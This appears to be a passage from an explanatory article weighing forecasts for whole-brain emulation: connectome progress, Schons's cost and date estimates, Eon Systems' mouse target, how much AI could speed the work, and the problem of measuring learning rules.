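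In April 2026 Januszewski and Rieger called the reconstruction of entire mammalian brains "far out of reach". They sound much less hopeful than Schons, whose five-year figure is based partly on PATHFINDER, a tool Januszewski helped develop. The two views are not quite contradictory, since Schons is describing what a well-funded project could do and the Google team is describing what anyone can do now.

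The zebrafish is a fairer test of short forecasts, because its map was already well advanced. Schons reported that researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google had recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval fish, scanned its brain, and expected to finish its connectome in 2026. By September they had released a preliminary version, but Januszewski and Jain still referred to the fully proofread map as upcoming. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, had already listed the zebrafish among the complete connectomes in December 2025. A delay of a few months would hardly matter on its own, but this brain has only about a thousandth as many neurons as a mouse's, and proofreading was the slowest part of the work.

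### From a fly to a person

A connectome is only one of the inputs to a working emulation, and Schons gives separate dates for emulations. He thinks researchers could build an accurate, well-validated model of a fly or a larval fish between 2029 and 2034 for about $100 million. A mouse model would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human model by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Each step depends on success at the previous one, and the human model would be generic.

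He calls these figures optimistic, and his error bars allow only for higher costs and later dates. The costs could be ten times higher, a mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and a human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. That puts a human emulation between the late 2040s and the late 2090s, so people who give "the late 2040s" as his forecast are quoting only the early end. Sandberg's median of 2064 falls well within this range.

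The Allen Institute also forecasts three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and expects a human emulation in a few decades. It was reporting on the study that Schons led, which one of its investigators co-authored, so this is not independent support.

Schons's budget for a human emulation looks tight. He estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices for microscopes and storage, several times what he allows for the whole emulation 20 years from now. If $30 billion were available for the map, that would be about 35 cents per neuron. Starting from $100 in 2024, the cost per neuron would reach that level in about 2066 if it kept falling at the rate it has since 1986. His date therefore requires costs to fall roughly twice as fast. The methods described above make that plausible, but so far they have achieved it only in small pieces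 of tissue.

Computing is less of an obstacle. Schons estimates that the simplest useful model of a mouse brain would need about 20 of today's graphics processors. A human one would need about 20,000, with one to three petabytes (one to three million gigabytes) of memory. If each processor rents for $2 an hour, the human model would cost $40,000 an hour to run, and moving data between processors would still slow it down. Dueweke (2025) reports that researchers have already run a detailed simulation of the mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. They must have estimated much of the wiring, because no complete mouse connectome existed.

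### A mouse by March 2028

Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly of March 2026, has a much earlier target. The Decoder reported at the time that Eon planned to emulate a mouse's brain within two years. ITC.ua's *ШІ навпаки* quotes Eon's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, as arguing that if a fly's brain can complete the loop from sensing to moving in a simulation, emulating a mouse's brain differs only in scale.

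That is nearly true of the computing. But Eon used a map of the fly brain that hundreds of other people had already made, and nobody has mapped a mouse brain. Its model of the fly also relied on shortcuts that don't improve with scale. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the walking comes from controllers trained to imitate real flies. The brain model steers these controllers through a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one should act. What the simulated fly sees has little effect on what it does, so the company calls the visual part somewhat "decorative". The model also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

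The company acknowledges this and adds that its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does. The missing parts would matter more in a mouse, because a mouse depends more on learning than a fly does.

Money is another problem. Untapped Ventures, one of Eon's investors, reports a first funding round of $3.5 million. That is under 4% of the most optimistic cost estimate for a mouse connectome, and about a third of 1% of Schons's estimate for a mouse emulation. Start-ups can raise more, but nine months into the two years, there was no sign of a finished mouse map or a mouse emulation from Eon or anyone else.

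### Which steps can AI hurry?

All these dates assume that people do most of the research. If AI can soon do it instead, the dates might move a long way, and how far depends on how much of the time goes on work that software can do. Suppose a share *s* of a project is such work, and AI makes it *k* times faster. The project then takes

1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

of its original time. In Wellcome's plan for the mouse, about 12 of the 17 years are for tracing and proofreading after the imaging is done, so *s* is about 0.7. AI that did all of this instantly would cut the project to five years, a speed-up of only 3.4 times, however clever it was. The remaining five years are for photographing the brain. Money can shorten those, since the plan amounts to 100 microscope-years and 100 microscopes could do it in one.

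Schons expects AI to help a lot with some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply. He points out that an emulation needs dozens of steps in sequence, many of which involve handling tissue at a pace set by chemistry. He adds that much of the skill is held only by people who have practised for years. New discoveries in biology could also add work. For example, researchers might find that they need hundreds of molecular labels to predict what a neuron does, and each extra round of staining takes time.

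The forum analysis that estimated a human scan at 16,000 microscope-years with expansion microscopy also covers how long an emulation would take if very capable AI arrived tomorrow and money were plentiful. Fixing, swelling and staining a block of tissue takes days, and the whole preparation takes at least several weeks. A human brain makes about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, so finishing in a year would require processing 3,300 blocks a day and running all 16,000 microscopes at once. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred suitable research instruments a year. Because scanning destroys the brain, a sensible team would also first run the whole process on at least one mouse to check that it was collecting the right information.

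Its author concludes that this could take about six months if nearly everything worked the first time, and more realistically a year or longer. The figures are rough, and an AI model helped to produce them, but the reasoning about physical steps is sound. A year is a long time during very fast AI progress, but decades shorter than Schons's schedule. Most of the dispute about the date is therefore about when such AI arrives and whether anyone would then spend billions of dollars on emulation.

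Some forecasts give even earlier dates. Clark (2025), in *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, reports that in the AI 2027 scenario brain uploading becomes an emerging technology in April 2028 and an existing one that October. He thinks this could be wrong by many months but not by many years. If AI surpasses human experts at the end of 2027, which the AI 2027 team still thinks is quite possible, ten months would remain for everything else. That is longer than the forum analysis's bare minimum, so the October date isn't impossible, but the world would need to start building microscopes at once and make almost no mistakes.

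Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, discussed a similar date without assuming superhuman AI. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he spoke of uploading a human brain within five years, or by May 2028, and of scanning every synapse in a year for less than $100 million. He thought transformers could learn the brain's structure much as they had learned language. Optimists now hope to scan a mouse brain for $100 million, and a human brain is about 2,400 times as large.

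Another speaker, David Dalrymple, planned for AI to arrive within ten years but gave it a narrower role. He favoured using expansion microscopy with fluorescent antibodies to identify the receptors at synapses, combined with experiments on slices of human brain and on organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. AI would fill in any values the measurements left out. This plan is more credible because people would still be collecting data for the AI to learn from.

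The workshop was held to see whether emulation could arrive early enough to make advanced AI safer, on the theory that software copied from people would share human values. Schons started with the same motive but is now less sure of it because AI is advancing so fast. If other kinds of AI can do intellectual work for far less than $40,000 an hour, emulation also loses most of its commercial appeal. AI could then make emulation much easier while giving people fewer reasons to pay for it, though medicine, curiosity and the wish to survive death would remain as motives.

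### The rules of learning

Learning may be the hardest part to speed up. One scan of a dead brain can record a synapse's place in the wiring, but a learning rule describes how the synapse changes after particular activity, so researchers need to know its state before and after. The microscopes that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can scan the same synapse twice. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) makes the related point that the fly's connectome doesn't show how a synapse changes with learning, or what happens when octopamine, a chemical that alters the state of an insect's brain, floods the system.

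The changes also happen at different speeds. Some synapses strengthen or weaken within a second, others change over hours as cells make new proteins, and whole synapses appear and vanish over days. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs affect the slower changes, so a rule that works for an hour in a dish may fail over a week in an animal.

Errors in a learning rule also accumulate. A synapse missing from the map is a single error at the start, but a rule that makes a synapse grow 1% too much every hour will leave it about 2.7 times too strong after 100 hours (1.01¹⁰⁰). Real brains have mechanisms that keep their activity in balance, which would limit the effect of such errors if the emulation reproduced them.

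To find the rules directly, researchers could grow neurons, stimulate them in a known way, then fix them and measure the result. Each sample gives a single end point, and the neurons take one to three months to mature, even if an AI designs the experiment. The forum analysis estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs. Simulating the molecules inside a synapse would avoid the wait, but with present methods it costs at least 1,000 times as much per measurement. Better algorithms could lower that cost, so AI might help enormously here.

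Researchers have had some success with a circuit whose function is well understood. Januszewski and Jain describe an elephantnose fish study that combined a connectome of part of the hindbrain with other data to explain how the fish learns to predict its own sensory signals. They call the resulting model the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. Researchers may also need to find each rule only once, if the differences between people lie mostly in their wiring.

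The minimum definition of an emulation does not require learning, so a team could announce a fly emulation in 2030 that meets the definition and matches every recording for a few minutes, but never learns to avoid a smell.
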